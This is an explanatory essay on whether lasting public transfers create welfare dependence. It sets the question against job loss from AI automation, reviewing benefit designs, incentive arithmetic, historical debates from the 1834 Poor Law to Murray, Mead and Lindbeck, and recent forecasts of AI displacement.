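# Welfare dependence and job loss from automation: temporary support, permanent support and the evidence for each

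## What dependence means, and three kinds of permanent job loss

Welfare dependence means that receiving public support itself makes a person less likely to work later. Automation makes the idea more important because governments must decide how much to pay people whose work machines have taken over, on what conditions and for how long. A worker who will soon find a comparable job needs an income until then, but one who never will may need support for decades, and people disagree about whether such long support would do harm.

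A transfer is money the state gives a person without receiving work or goods in return. Displacement is the loss of a job because nobody needs the work any longer or a machine does it. US employers announced 97,006 job cuts in May 2026 and named AI as the reason for 38,579 of them, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The count appears in *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026), from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), which promotes unconditional payments.

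### The main forms of support

| Form | Who receives it | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | People who recently lost a job | A limited time, usually months | A new job or the time limit |
| Means-tested aid | Households with income below a set level | As long as the need lasts, unless the programme sets a limit | Rising income |
| Disability insurance | People whom officials find unable to work because of ill health | Open-ended | Recovery, a return to substantial work, or pension age |
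| Guaranteed income | A chosen group, such as poor parents in one city | Often a fixed period | The end of the scheme |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Everyone | No end date | A change in the law |

Unemployment insurance usually ties the payment to the lost wage. In the United States, according to a Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fact sheet, it is a percentage of the person's earnings over a recent 52-week period, up to a state maximum, and most states pay it for at most 26 weeks. Some states stop sooner. *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a Washington research institute, listed Arkansas and Iowa at 16 weeks. Several others raise or lower their maximum as the state's unemployment rate changes. Such a rule contains a trigger, a measured condition that switches a benefit on or off automatically.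 Claimants also have duties. In New York, they must be ready, willing and able to work and keep a written record of their job search, according to ACCESS NYC's *NYS Unemployment Insurance (UI)*.

Eligibility for means-tested aid, or social assistance, depends on a person's income, not on how they came to need help. Immervoll, Jenkins and Königs (2015), in *Are Recipients of Social Assistance 'Benefit Dependent'?*, point out that its importance varies by country. In much of continental Europe it is a fallback behind stronger first-line benefits, while in Australia and New Zealand it is the main benefit.

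Disability insurance requires claimants to show that they cannot work, while unemployment insurance requires them to be able to. A displaced worker with a bad back might qualify for either, but would have to look for a job to receive unemployment insurance and could lose disability payments by finding one.

Guaranteed income and UBI drop both tests. American guaranteed income schemes have so far gone to selected groups and usually paid no more than about 1,000 dollars a month, according to The New Republic, and their supporters tend to present them as a bridge to a better job or to study. UBI extends the payment to everyone. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, describes it as regular, unconditional cash that provides a basic level of security regardless of employment or wealth. Few proposals would replace a whole wage.

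### How a benefit changes the reward for work

A transfer can reduce work in two ways. People may work less because they have more money, regardless of what another hour of work pays (the income effect). They may also work less because the benefit shrinks as their earnings rise, so another hour of work adds less to their income (the substitution effect).

Suppose a person can earn 20 dollars an hour and receives 1,000 dollars a month when not working. One rule reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned, while the other lets the person keep the full 1,000 dollars regardless of earnings.

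| Hours worked in the month | Earnings | Total income, shrinking benefit | Total income, unconditional payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 800 | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| 80 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,600 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 160 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 4,200 |

The formula for the shrinking benefit is B = G − tY, where G is the guarantee (here 1,000 dollars), t is the withdrawal rate (0.5) and Y is earnings (Moffitt, 2003, *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy*). The benefit reaches zero at the break-even point, Y = G/t, which here is 2,000 dollars. Below that point, each extra dollar of earnings raises total income by 1 − t dollars (*The negative income tax*, 1981), so an hour of work adds 10 dollars instead of 20.

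Suppose the person was working 80 hours a month before either benefit existed. The shrinking benefit adds 200 dollars, which has a small income effect, but it halves the reward for the next hour of work. The unconditional payment adds 1,000 dollars, which has a much larger income effect, but does not change that reward. Theory does not determine which benefit will cut this person's hours more. The unconditional payment also costs the state more, and if higher income taxes finance it, taxpayers keep less from their next hour of work, so part of the substitution effect shifts to them.

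Lowering the withdrawal rate can encourage some people to start work and others to work less. At a rate of 100 percent, a recipient gains nothing from work until earnings pass 1,000 dollars. Cutting the rate to 50 percent gives that recipient a reason to start, but it also raises the break-even point to 2,000 dollars. People who earned too much to qualify before become eligible, and they can now work less while losing only half the pay. Moffitt shows that total hours across the population may rise or fall as a result.

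Households often face several withdrawal rules at once, and the rates add up. *The origins of "dependency"*, by the Harvard policy scholar Ellwood, reproduces a congressional calculation for a mother of two in Pennsylvania under the rules of 1989. After day care, taxes and reduced benefits, a job paying 10,000 dollars a year left her only about 1,500 dollars better off than having no job. She also lost her public health insurance.

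The effect of a payment also depends on how long it is promised to last. A thousand dollars a month comes to 36,000 dollars over three years and 360,000 over thirty, and someone who can count on the larger sum is richer from the first month. In *The Work Response*, Burtless therefore expects a permanent payment to have a bigger income effect than a short one, unless workers care very little about money they will receive years from now.

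### Three claims behind one word

A person who works fewer hours while a benefit lasts, and returns to full hours when it stops, has responded to an incentive. Calling that person dependent is a stronger claim, and in public debate people also use the word "dependence" to make two other claims.

Welfare dependence sometimes means only that people receive a lot of support, or receive it for a long time. The US government report *Indicators of Welfare Dependence*, for example, counts a family as dependent if more than half of its income in a year comes from certain welfare programmes and that income is not tied to work activities. This measure is usable because it leaves out causes, so a family in a town whose only large employer has closed counts the same as a family that turned down three jobs.

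In the strict sense, dependence means that receiving a benefit causes a person to work less later. If two people had identical prospects and only one received the benefit, that person would later work less than the other.

Dependence can also be cultural, with norms spreading it from parents to children or among neighbours. *Welfare dependency*, Arthur's research paper for the Australian Parliament, describes the idea that long reliance on support weakens character or creates a defeatism that spreads, so that people stay on benefits even when jobs are available. Arthur also quotes Ellwood and his colleague Mary Jo Bane, who complained that the term "dependency" is sometimes "nothing more than a synonym for long-term welfare use", yet often implies blame.

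Ellwood's paper sets out three explanations for long stays on welfare, which only partly match these claims. The first is that people may be making reasonable choices among bad options. If so, leaving should be about as hard in the fifth year as in the first, and better wages or withdrawing benefits more slowly as earnings rise should help. People in this position can receive welfare for a very long time without being dependent in the strict sense. The second is that people may have lost confidence after repeated failure and years of dealing with an intrusive bureaucracy, so that each further year makes leaving harder. The third is that the people around them may hold different values about work.

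### Why long receipt does not prove dependence

People who have drawn support for years are less likely to leave it than people who have just started. This can happen even if no individual's chance of leaving changes, because the people most likely to leave tend to do so early. The pattern by itself therefore doesn't show that time on support makes people less likely to leave.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 new welfare recipients, half have good prospects and a 50 percent chance of leaving in any year, and the other half have poor prospects and a 10 percent chance. These chances never change. In the first year 600 people leave, or 30 percent. Of the 1,400 who remain, 340 leave in the second year, or 24 percent. In the third year 206 of the remaining 1,060 leave, or 19 percent. The exit rate falls because people with good prospects leave sooner. Economists call this selection, and it can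 make a programme appear to cause dependence when it doesn't.

Counting recipients on a single day further exaggerates how common long stays are. Suppose twelve people each draw a benefit for one month of the year, one after another, while a thirteenth draws it all year. On any day, one of the two recipients is long-term, although twelve of the year's thirteen stays are short.

Researchers try to separate selection from causation with a model of roughly this form:

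p(i,t) = βZ(i,t−1) + γy(i,t−1) + α(i) + u(i,t)

Here p is the tendency of person i to receive support in year t, and the person receives it when p is above zero. Z stands for recorded traits, such as education and health, and y equals 1 if the person received support the year before and 0 otherwise. α stands for lasting traits missing from the data, and u for passing luck. Chay, Hoynes and Hyslop identify γ with the "welfare trap". If γ is positive, receiving support last year makes receiving it this year more likely, even when comparing people who are otherwise alike. Immervoll and colleagues call this effect genuine state dependence, and they call persistence in receipt spurious when it comes from lasting differences between people. To measure the genuine part, a researcher uses the model to predict everyone's chance of receipt twice, once as if all had received support the year before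 and once as if none had, and averages the difference.

Even a positive γ does not establish the cause. People lose skills while out of work, and employers may see a career gap as a warning sign. Immervoll and colleagues think it likely that much of the apparent persistence in benefit receipt is persistence in unemployment, poverty or low pay. This distinction is important for displaced workers, who would lose skills and contacts during a year without work whether or not they received benefits. Showing that benefits caused the harm requires comparing similar people, equally out of work, who received different support.

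### Permanent for whom?

A job loss is temporary if employment and pay return to about their earlier level, and permanent if they do not. It can be permanent for one worker, for an occupation or place, or for the whole economy.

A hypothetical translator, aged 54, earns 4,000 dollars a month translating German contracts into English until her clients switch to AI. Over the next three years, employers elsewhere create as many jobs as AI has removed, many of them in home care and electrical installation, and national employment and average pay recover. She takes a job in a school office at 2,500 dollars a month and stays at about that wage until she retires. Her loss is permanent, even though the economy's was temporary. Translation also declines permanently as an occupation, but a 27-year-old colleague who retrains as an electrician and is earning 4,000 dollars a month again within three years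 has only a temporary loss.

Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's Federal Employment Agency, thinks AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years while a similar number may emerge, according to *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026). Total employment in Germany could therefore stay level, but Mureithi adds that the workers who lose the old jobs may lack the skills, experience or opportunities to move into the new ones.

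The older translator may also qualify for neither unemployment insurance nor means-tested aid. Unemployment insurance stops when she starts at the school, and at 2,500 dollars a month she may earn too much for means-tested aid. Wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a new job at lower pay, would cover part of the 1,500 dollars she has lost each month.

A place can lose its work in the same way, when its main employer closes and the new jobs open several hundred kilometres away. Workers who move may recover, but those who stay, perhaps because they cannot sell their house, may not.

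A permanent loss for the whole economy means that employers overall want less human labour than before, so the number of jobs, pay or both settle at a lower level. Retraining can still help one person find work, but often by putting that person ahead of someone else competing for the remaining jobs.

### Three views, and what divides them

The first view is that lasting payments teach people to live without working. *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (Bandoch and Corinth, 2026) opposes UBI on this ground, and an essay from the Hoover Institution adds that society would lose whatever the non-workers might have produced. The second view is that displacement will probably be temporary, for most people and for the economy, and that support should carry workers to their next job. The third view is that AI may permanently lower the demand for human work, in which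 case living on transfers would be normal and not a failing.

Two papers that reach different conclusions about income support both make the case for lasting payments depend on how far, and for how long, machines replace human work. *UBI Needs AGI to Make Sense*, from the American Enterprise Institute, is sceptical of universal basic income (UBI) today but finds the best case for it in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), where machines match or exceed people in both mental and physical work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, would turn to long-term income support if AI permanently reduces demand for labour. He also favours wage insurance and tax incentives against layoffs to slow or reduce displacement.

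Much of the dispute is therefore about facts. These include how much cash payments reduce work, whether promising them for longer reduces it more, and whether any reduction outlasts the payments or spreads to children and neighbours. It also matters whether displaced workers find comparable jobs again and whether overall demand for human work recovers. How people fare on lasting support without a job is partly a factual question and partly a question about what makes a life go well. Governments have to choose a benefit before most of these questions are answered, so it is important to know how early a permanent job loss can be distinguished from a temporary one.

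## The view that lasting transfers create dependence

The claim that lasting support accustoms people to living without work is about two centuries old. Its proponents have disagreed about what causes the harm, and one of the best known later proposed a basic income.

### The English Poor Law report of 1834

Before 1834, English parishes supported the poor from a local property tax. Many in the rural south also topped up wages that fell short of what a labourer's family needed. Senior and Chadwick give an example in the *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834* from Coggeshall in Essex, where the local scale entitled a family with four children to 11 shillings and sixpence a week. The parish added 1 shilling and sixpence to the wages of a good labourer who earned 10 shillings, added 3 shillings and sixpence for a worse one who earned 8 shillings, and paid the whole sum to a man whom nobody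 would employ. In the formula B = G − tY, the withdrawal rate t was 100 percent, so all three families had the same income.

The report's remedy, which became known as "less eligibility", was to make life on relief less attractive than the life of the lowest-paid independent labourer. The commissioners called every penny above that level "a bounty on indolence and vice", in a passage that The Victorian Web reproduces. They thought parishes could safely give relief under strict rules, even to people fit for work, and did not want to abolish it.

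They also explained why the system was hard to change. Labourers valued the security. Farmers could hire men by the day and leave the parish to pay part of their wages, and a high poor rate gave farmers an argument for a lower rent. Cottage owners could often rely on the parish to pay their tenants' rent. This is an early version of the argument that a benefit creates its own political support, although most of the supporters it describes are not poor.

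The evidence came from questionnaires and from witnesses whom assistant commissioners interviewed around the country. Senior and Chadwick admit that perhaps half of the returned questionnaires had no value, but argue that errors would tend to cancel out across many thousands of witnesses. Having more witnesses would reduce the effect of random errors, but would not correct a prejudice that most magistrates and farmers shared.

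The economists Clark and Page (2008) later tested the report's conclusion and found no evidence that the old system had any social costs, including lost work. They could estimate the effects of generous relief because parishes had differed greatly in whom they helped and how much they paid, as the published version, *Welfare reform, 1834*, explains. In Coggeshall, extra earnings did bring a family nothing, but the result suggests that the harm the commissioners inferred from such cases did not occur on the scale they feared.

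### Roosevelt's warning about relief

A century later Franklin Roosevelt, who greatly expanded the American welfare state, made a similar complaint. In his *Annual Message to Congress* (1935), he called relief "a narcotic, a subtle destroyer of the human spirit". About five million unemployed people were then on the relief rolls, and he considered three and a half million of them employable.

He called them victims of a national depression and said the federal government should give them useful work until private employers took them back. The pay would be higher than relief but low enough that nobody would refuse a private job for it, which is close to the rule of 1834. In the same speech he promised proposals for unemployment and old-age insurance.

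People on relief in 1935 were also out of work, so Roosevelt could not tell whether relief or unemployment had demoralised them. If unemployment was the cause, ending relief would only have made them poorer, while a public job would have helped in either case. His plan also assumed that private jobs would return. If they did not, the government would have had to keep employing people indefinitely or go back to paying relief.

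### Murray and Mead

The most important source of the modern American argument is *Losing Ground* (1984), by the political scientist Charles Murray. "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead," he wrote. He illustrated this with an imaginary couple, Harold and Phyllis, who are young, poor and expecting a child. He kept their values the same and changed only the rules, from those of 1960 to those of 1970. Under the 1960 rules, welfare pays little and Phyllis would lose it if Harold lived with her, so they marry and he takes a dull minimum-wage job. Under the 1970 rules, the benefit is higher and they can live together unmarried without losing it, so Harold has less reason to keep the job.

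Murray also argued that once officials and reformers treated all poor people as victims of circumstance, low-paid families who supported themselves no longer earned special respect for doing so. As a thought experiment, he proposed abolishing federal income support for working-age people.

Ellwood and the economist Lawrence Summers replied in *Is Welfare Really the Problem?* (1986) that the timing didn't fit Murray's theory. After the early 1970s, inflation reduced the value of cash welfare, yet the share of children living with single mothers kept rising. A defender of Murray can answer that norms, once weakened, don't recover as soon as benefits fall. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because growth in single motherhood would then fit it whether benefits were rising or falling.

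In *In Our Hands* (2006), Murray proposed replacing existing transfers with a cash grant of $10,000 a year for every American aged 21 or over. According to the Economic Strategy Group's *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019), he mainly wanted to streamline a complicated and sometimes counterproductive system. People could take a job or marry without losing the grant, and relatives and neighbours could expect someone with a guaranteed income to manage it responsibly. By 2016 Murray also cited automation, and wrote that within a few decades Americans would need to be able to live well without a conventional job. The proposal is more consistent with his 1984 position than it seems, because he had mainly attacked support that people keep by not working, and he insisted that the grant replace that support, not add to it.

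In *Beyond Entitlement* (1986), Lawrence Mead, another political scientist, argued that welfare did harm because recipients had to do nothing in return, and that its generosity mattered less. He doubted that better financial incentives would change much. He thought work should be an obligation of citizenship, like paying taxes, and that the state should enforce it. On this view, an unconditional grant is a mistake even if it doesn't reduce the reward for work.

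Mead's argument depends on people being able to find jobs, and he maintained that low-wage jobs were available. That is often true for a displaced worker in a growing economy. But if employers as a whole wanted less labour, some people could not meet a duty to work however hard they tried.

### How the effect could build up

Suppose a warehouse worker loses her job to a machine and receives a payment with no end date. She turns down an offer she would once have taken, because the payment reduces her need to earn (the income effect) and, if it shrinks as she earns, also reduces what she gains by working (the substitution effect). After some years her skills and contacts have faded, so the jobs open to her pay less and the payment looks better by comparison. Meanwhile, more of her neighbours live on such payments, and she feels less shame about doing so. Eventually recipients and their families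 are so numerous that politicians who propose cuts lose elections.

Refusing the job offer and losing her skills could make her dependent without any change in culture, provided the benefit kept her out of work. The loss of shame about claiming benefits turns this individual response into a culture of dependence. The Swedish economist Assar Lindbeck did most to develop that part of the theory.

Lindbeck's *Welfare State Disincentives with Endogenous Habits and Norms* starts from the idea that habit and social pressure keep people working even when benefits make work less worthwhile. People follow such norms more readily when many others do. A generous benefit may therefore have little effect for years, until a large economic shock breaks the habit for many people at once. Lindbeck calls this a "ketchup effect", because ketchup often stays in the bottle at first and then comes out all at once.

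Lasting transfers may create dependence partly by changing how parents raise their children. Lindbeck and Nyberg, in *Raising Children to Work Hard*, point out that loving parents cannot credibly threaten to let an idle adult child go hungry, so they have a reason to teach the child early that living off others is wrong. Generous social insurance weakens that reason, and the effect on work appears only when the children grow up. Lindbeck and Nyberg report empirical support for this prediction.

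### A model in which stigma falls as claims rise

The best-known formal version is in Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1999), in *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State*. Each person chooses between working and living on a transfer, and feels some stigma, or social discomfort, about the transfer. The more people live off their own work, the stronger that discomfort is. In simplified form, a person claims the transfer if

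L > g + s(x)

where L is the value of time off to that person, g is the gain from working over claiming, and s(x) is the stigma when a share x of the population claims.

In an invented example, working brings a gain of 4 units. The stigma of claiming benefits is 5 units if fewer than 20 percent of people claim them and 1 unit if more than half do. People differ in how much they value time off.

| Share of people | Value of time off | Net benefit of claiming when stigma is 5 | Net benefit of claiming when stigma is 1 |
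|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | +1 | +5 |
| 60% | 7 | −2 | +2 |
| 30% | 3 | −6 | −2 |

If few people claim, stigma is 5 and only the top group finds claiming worthwhile. That group is 10 percent of the population, so stigma stays at 5. If many people claim, stigma is 1 and the middle group claims too. Claimants are then 70 percent of the population, so stigma stays at 1. Both outcomes are stable, even though the people, their tastes and the benefit are the same in each.

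A temporary shock can move this society from one outcome to the other. Suppose stigma falls evenly from 5 to 1 as the share of claimants rises from 20 to 50 percent, and half of the middle group lose their jobs in a recession. Claimants then make up 40 percent of the population, and stigma falls to about 2.3. The rest of the middle group would get 7 − 2.3 = 4.7 from claiming and only 4 from working, so they stop working too. By the time employers offer the old jobs again, stigma has fallen to 1 and nobody in the middle group wants them. In a milder recession where claims peak at 30 percent, below the tipping point of 35 percent, stigma falls only to about 3.7 and people go back to work.

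The change is also harder to undo than to prevent. Before the recession, the middle group would have kept working as long as the gain from work was above 2, but afterwards the gain has to rise above 6 for them to return to work.

In *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics*, Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (2003) add a delay before the norm responds to the number of claimants. They show that a temporary change in unemployment can still lead to a lasting increase in claims. With the delay, the length of a shock matters as well as its size, because a short recession may end before attitudes change.

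People in these models also vote on taxes and transfers. Claimants can outvote everyone else when they make up 70 percent of voters, but not when they make up 10 percent. Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1996), in *Social Norms, the Welfare State, and Voting*, show that a gradual change in outside conditions can produce a sudden jump in what voters choose. However, the 2003 paper also finds that when the norm erodes as claims rise, voters choose less generous benefits than they otherwise would, which weakens the political step in the argument.

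The example proves only that such a trap is possible. If time off were worth 4.5 to the middle group instead of 7, they would never claim, and the only stable outcome would be 10 percent. A fragile work norm also does not settle how generous benefits should be. *Endogenous social norms*, a paper from Lund University, finds that when the state can observe how productive people are, the risk of eroding the norm favours a lower benefit, but the stigma claimants suffer favours a higher one.

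The model doesn't fit the AI debate neatly, for two reasons. First, nobody has to apply for a UBI, so receiving it would carry no stigma, and any norm would have to be against not working. Second, the model treats the high-claim outcome as a choice by people who could work. If the old jobs never came back, most of the 70 percent would be out of work however they felt about it, and low stigma would spare them some unhappiness with little loss of production.

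### The argument against UBI as an answer to AI

Bandoch and Corinth published their article in *National Review* on 18 November 2026, shortly after the Democrats won control of Congress. They warn that an alliance of Democrats and technology companies could turn UBI into an entitlement that weakens the incentive to work. They argue that UBI could cost trillions of dollars a year, bring back inflation and make it harder for poor people to move up. They see work incentives, training and apprenticeships as better alternatives.

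In remarks quoted by AEI, Corinth also says that short-term payments probably understate the effects of a permanent national policy, so effects that look small in trials could still matter. His review with Hannah Mayhew of 122 guaranteed income pilots, summarised in The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show*, provides part of the evidence for the wider case.

James Rogan argues in the Washington Examiner's *Universal basic income is the wrong response to AI* that children who grow up among adults without jobs copy them, and that a national UBI would entrench this pattern. Solon and Gramm extend the objection to temporary help in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, warning that safety nets for the transition could leave millions of workers idle.

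The preference for work over UBI extends beyond conservatives. Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, said in June 2026 that Americans should prosper through "dignified work", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Up to 50 Million Jobs Could Be Vulnerable to AI* (2026). Opponents have also won bans on guaranteed income programmes in Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas and South Dakota, according to *Guaranteed Failure*, a paper by FGA, which campaigns against such payments. The bans prevent public trials in those states that could test FGA's claims.

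Training and apprenticeships are good answers to displacement if jobs are available afterwards, and most of these writers think they will be. Rogan says no historical evidence supports the idea that AI will make work obsolete. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea*, which says that UBI "would deliver dependence", also recommends retraining and entrepreneurship. Past recoveries support these writers only if AI, like earlier technologies, leaves people plenty of work that machines cannot do more cheaply. AEI's *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn't Gotten the Memo* accepts that AI may someday change the case but sees no reason to expand benefits now.

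In *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into*, Widerquist raises an objection that would apply even if jobs remained plentiful. He rejects as a myth the idea that people who work less are worth less, and he thinks supporters of UBI should say so openly. Bandoch and Corinth could agree about human worth and still object that somebody has to produce what non-workers consume.

### Missing jobs and a loaded word

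The sociologist William Julius Wilson agreed with conservatives that some poor neighbourhoods had developed habits that kept people out of work, but he argued that the loss of jobs had caused those habits. In *When Work Disappears* (1996) he described three neighbourhoods in Chicago's old Black Belt, where 69 percent of males aged 14 and over worked in a typical week in 1950, and 37 percent of those aged 16 and over did in 1990. Factories and shops had closed or moved away. Wilson argued that people without jobs lost the daily routine of work, and then their confidence that their efforts would succeed. Their children grew up seeing few adults who went to work. His proposals included public jobs modelled on those of the 1930s.

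Murray had already raised the difficulty for this account that young Black men began to leave the labour force in the late 1960s, when the national economy was booming. Mead added that immigrants were finding low-paid work in the same cities. Wilson's defenders can reply that a national boom does little to help a neighbourhood whose factory has closed, and that employers may hire an immigrant while turning away a local applicant. Wilson reported that many Chicago employers were reluctant to hire Black men from the inner city.

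The two accounts can also both be true. In the Lindbeck model, a loss of jobs starts the process, and the benefit then keeps people from going back to work. Wilson gives good grounds for looking at employers before blaming claimants, but his evidence doesn't show how quickly the habits would fade if the jobs returned.

In *A Genealogy of Dependency* (1994), the philosopher Nancy Fraser and the historian Linda Gordon questioned the word itself by tracing how its meaning changed. In preindustrial England, being dependent meant being subordinate to someone else, which was normal for most people, including wage labourers, and carried little shame. With industrialisation, white working men came to claim that a wage made them independent, while paupers, slaves, colonial subjects and housewives were still considered dependent. By the late twentieth century, most legal forms of subordination had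 gone, and Americans increasingly used the word for a defect of character, which they likened to addiction. They applied it to mothers on welfare but rarely to retired people on Social Security.

This history undermines the assumption that people have always found it shameful to live without a wage. If the link between wages and independence arose with industrial employment, it could weaken without anyone's character getting worse. The history cannot show whether a benefit reduces later work. Researchers can measure that effect whatever they call it, and the strict definition of dependence involves no blame.

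### What the view predicts

The dependence view and its rivals all expect claims to rise when machines take jobs. They disagree about what happens afterwards.

| Situation | The dependence view expects | Its rivals expect |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar displaced workers receive support for different lengths of time | The one with longer support works less, even after it ends | Any difference fades once the support ends |
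| Jobs return after a long slump | Many people stay on benefits where benefits are generous | Claims fall as employers hire |
| Jobs stay scarce and the state cuts benefits | Employment rises noticeably | Poverty rises and employment changes little |
| Children of jobless parents grow up | Those whose parents had more generous support work less | The parents' lack of work matters, not the support |

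High numbers of benefit claims after a recovery would not confirm the view, since the slump itself could have caused them. But if places with more generous benefits still had more people out of work years after the jobs came back than other places with similar job losses, Wilson's account would not explain the difference.

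## The view that displacement is temporary and support should bridge it

Economists who think displacement will be temporary accept that AI will take many jobs. They expect employers to create about as many new ones within a few years, as happened after earlier technologies, and favor supporting displaced workers until then. Even if these economists are right about total employment, some workers may never regain their old pay.

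### Why economists expect work to return

Suppose AI halves the hours an accounting firm needs for each set of accounts, and the firm cuts its prices. If customers order twice as many sets, the firm needs as many hours as before. If they order three times as many, it has to hire, but if they order only 50 percent more, it needs a quarter fewer hours. Lower prices therefore save these jobs only if customers buy much more.

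The investment bank Goldman Sachs finds that US employment is rising in occupations where AI mostly helps workers and falling in those where it can replace them. The net effect, according to the bank, slows job growth by roughly 16,000 jobs a month. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, an article in Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026), reports that he has since used the demand argument himself, saying that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. They would all stay as busy as before only if customers bought ten times as much.

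Customers who pay less for accounts can also spend the savings on other things. About a million Americans now work in occupations that emerged over the last 30 years in pet care, nail salons, tutoring and athletic coaching, according to Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026). Most of these jobs depended on customers having more money rather than on a new invention.

Finally, technology creates new kinds of work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist David Autor and his colleagues that about six in ten Americans working in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

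### The displacement and reinstatement effects

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people (the displacement effect). Cheaper production also raises output, so employers need more people for the tasks that machines have not taken (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines create extra demand for labour (the reinstatement effect).

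In an invented economy, people do 100 tasks, and each task employs one million of them.

| Step | Tasks people do | Workers per task | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1 million | 100 million |
| AI takes over 30 tasks | 70 | 1 million | 70 million |
| Output grows by 25 percent | 70 | 1.25 million | 87.5 million |
| People take on 10 new tasks | 80 | 1.25 million | 100 million |

With five new tasks instead of ten, employers would need only 93.75 million people. The others would be out of work, or wages would fall until employers hired them.

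The theory does not fix the number of new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In a June 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast, Acemoglu said no general law of economics makes job creation match job destruction. Job creation exceeded destruction in the 1950s and 1960s, he said, but has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s, and a smaller share of men without a college degree now have jobs. He expects AI to cause a net loss of less than 2 to 4 percent of jobs within five years, and a larger loss after that if companies keep investing mainly in replacing workers.

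Jobs can also return at lower pay. In the same podcast, Neil Thompson of MIT gave the example of taxi drivers. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of their work, knowing the streets. Many more people could then do the job, so the number of drivers rose and their pay fell.

New jobs tend to appear later than the losses. Esposito and Zhang, who both have ties to the AI company micro1, explain that an established firm already has customers and can use AI to save labour at once, while a new firm has to develop a product and find buyers before it hires many people. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year while existing firms lost jobs overall. These figures don't measure how many of the new firms existed because of computers.

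### How long the disruption might last

The best-known forecast is by the Goldman economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, who estimated in August 2025 that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers, with a range of 3 to 14 percent, and raise unemployment by half a percentage point during the transition. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) explains the method. In the past, each percentage point of productivity growth from new technology raised the unemployment rate by about 0.3 points, and the effect disappeared after two years. Briggs and Dong expect AI to raise productivity by 15 percent, which over ten years is about 1.5 points a year and implies a rise in unemployment of roughly half a point (1.5 × 0.3).

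The two years are how long the economy took to absorb a given burst of displacement. If companies take ten years to adopt AI, new groups of workers will keep losing their jobs throughout, so a government might need to run a "temporary" programme for more than a decade.

AEI's *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) reports that the bank added less favourable cases in January 2026. Unemployment would peak about 1.2 percentage points higher if companies adopted AI faster or if the technology replaced more labour than earlier technologies did. In a combined downside case, the rise would be 2.4 points, or roughly four million people.

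By June, Briggs had raised his estimate of displacement to about 9 percent, or 15 million workers over ten years. He was now counting workers as they left their jobs, rather than the number unemployed at a given time, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). He estimated that each 1 percent gain in productivity would raise job destruction by 0.5 to 0.6 percent over the next two years. At the upper figure, a 15 percent gain would displace 9 percent of workers. Briggs still expected unemployment to rise by less than one point, provided that most displaced workers found a job within a year.

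Most of the optimism depends on that condition. Fifteen million people over ten years averages 1.5 million a year, and the total is 9 percent of a workforce of about 167 million.

| Time each displaced worker takes to find a job | Out of work because of AI | Share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 750,000 at any time | 0.45% |
| Two years | 3 million at any time | 1.8% |
| Never | 15 million by the tenth year | 9% |

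Briggs bases his confidence on how many jobs the US economy creates. Employers create about 30 million a year and eliminate about 29 million. A 5 percent increase in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year, enough to match the displacement. The new jobs would still have to suit the people who lost the old ones.

Briggs's October update was less reassuring about timing. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that companies have tended to put off automating until recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. A recession could therefore concentrate many years of displacement into one or two, when unemployment insurance is already under strain. Briggs also expects slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3 percent.

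In Esposito and Zhang's theoretical model, if AI suddenly becomes 50 percent more efficient, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent at once and recover after about three years. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours never fall by more than about a quarter of a percent, but they take almost seven years to recover. When Esposito and Zhang assume a stronger income effect, hours are still about half a percent below their old path after 15 years, because richer households choose to work less.

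The model leaves out much of what worries displaced workers. In it, wages adjust until everyone who wants to work at the going rate can do so, so real wages first fall by 9 percent in the sudden case. Critics of the temporary view also doubt Esposito and Zhang's assumptions that AI's output always needs some human checking and that every new product needs paid staff to maintain it.

So far the disruption has been small. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Over a similar period, construction employment linked to data centres rose 319,000 above its normal trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished. Employers attributed only 1,265 job cuts to AI in October, down from the record in May. But layoff counts miss the jobs that companies never advertise, and Goldman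 expects AI displacement to have a larger effect after 2027.

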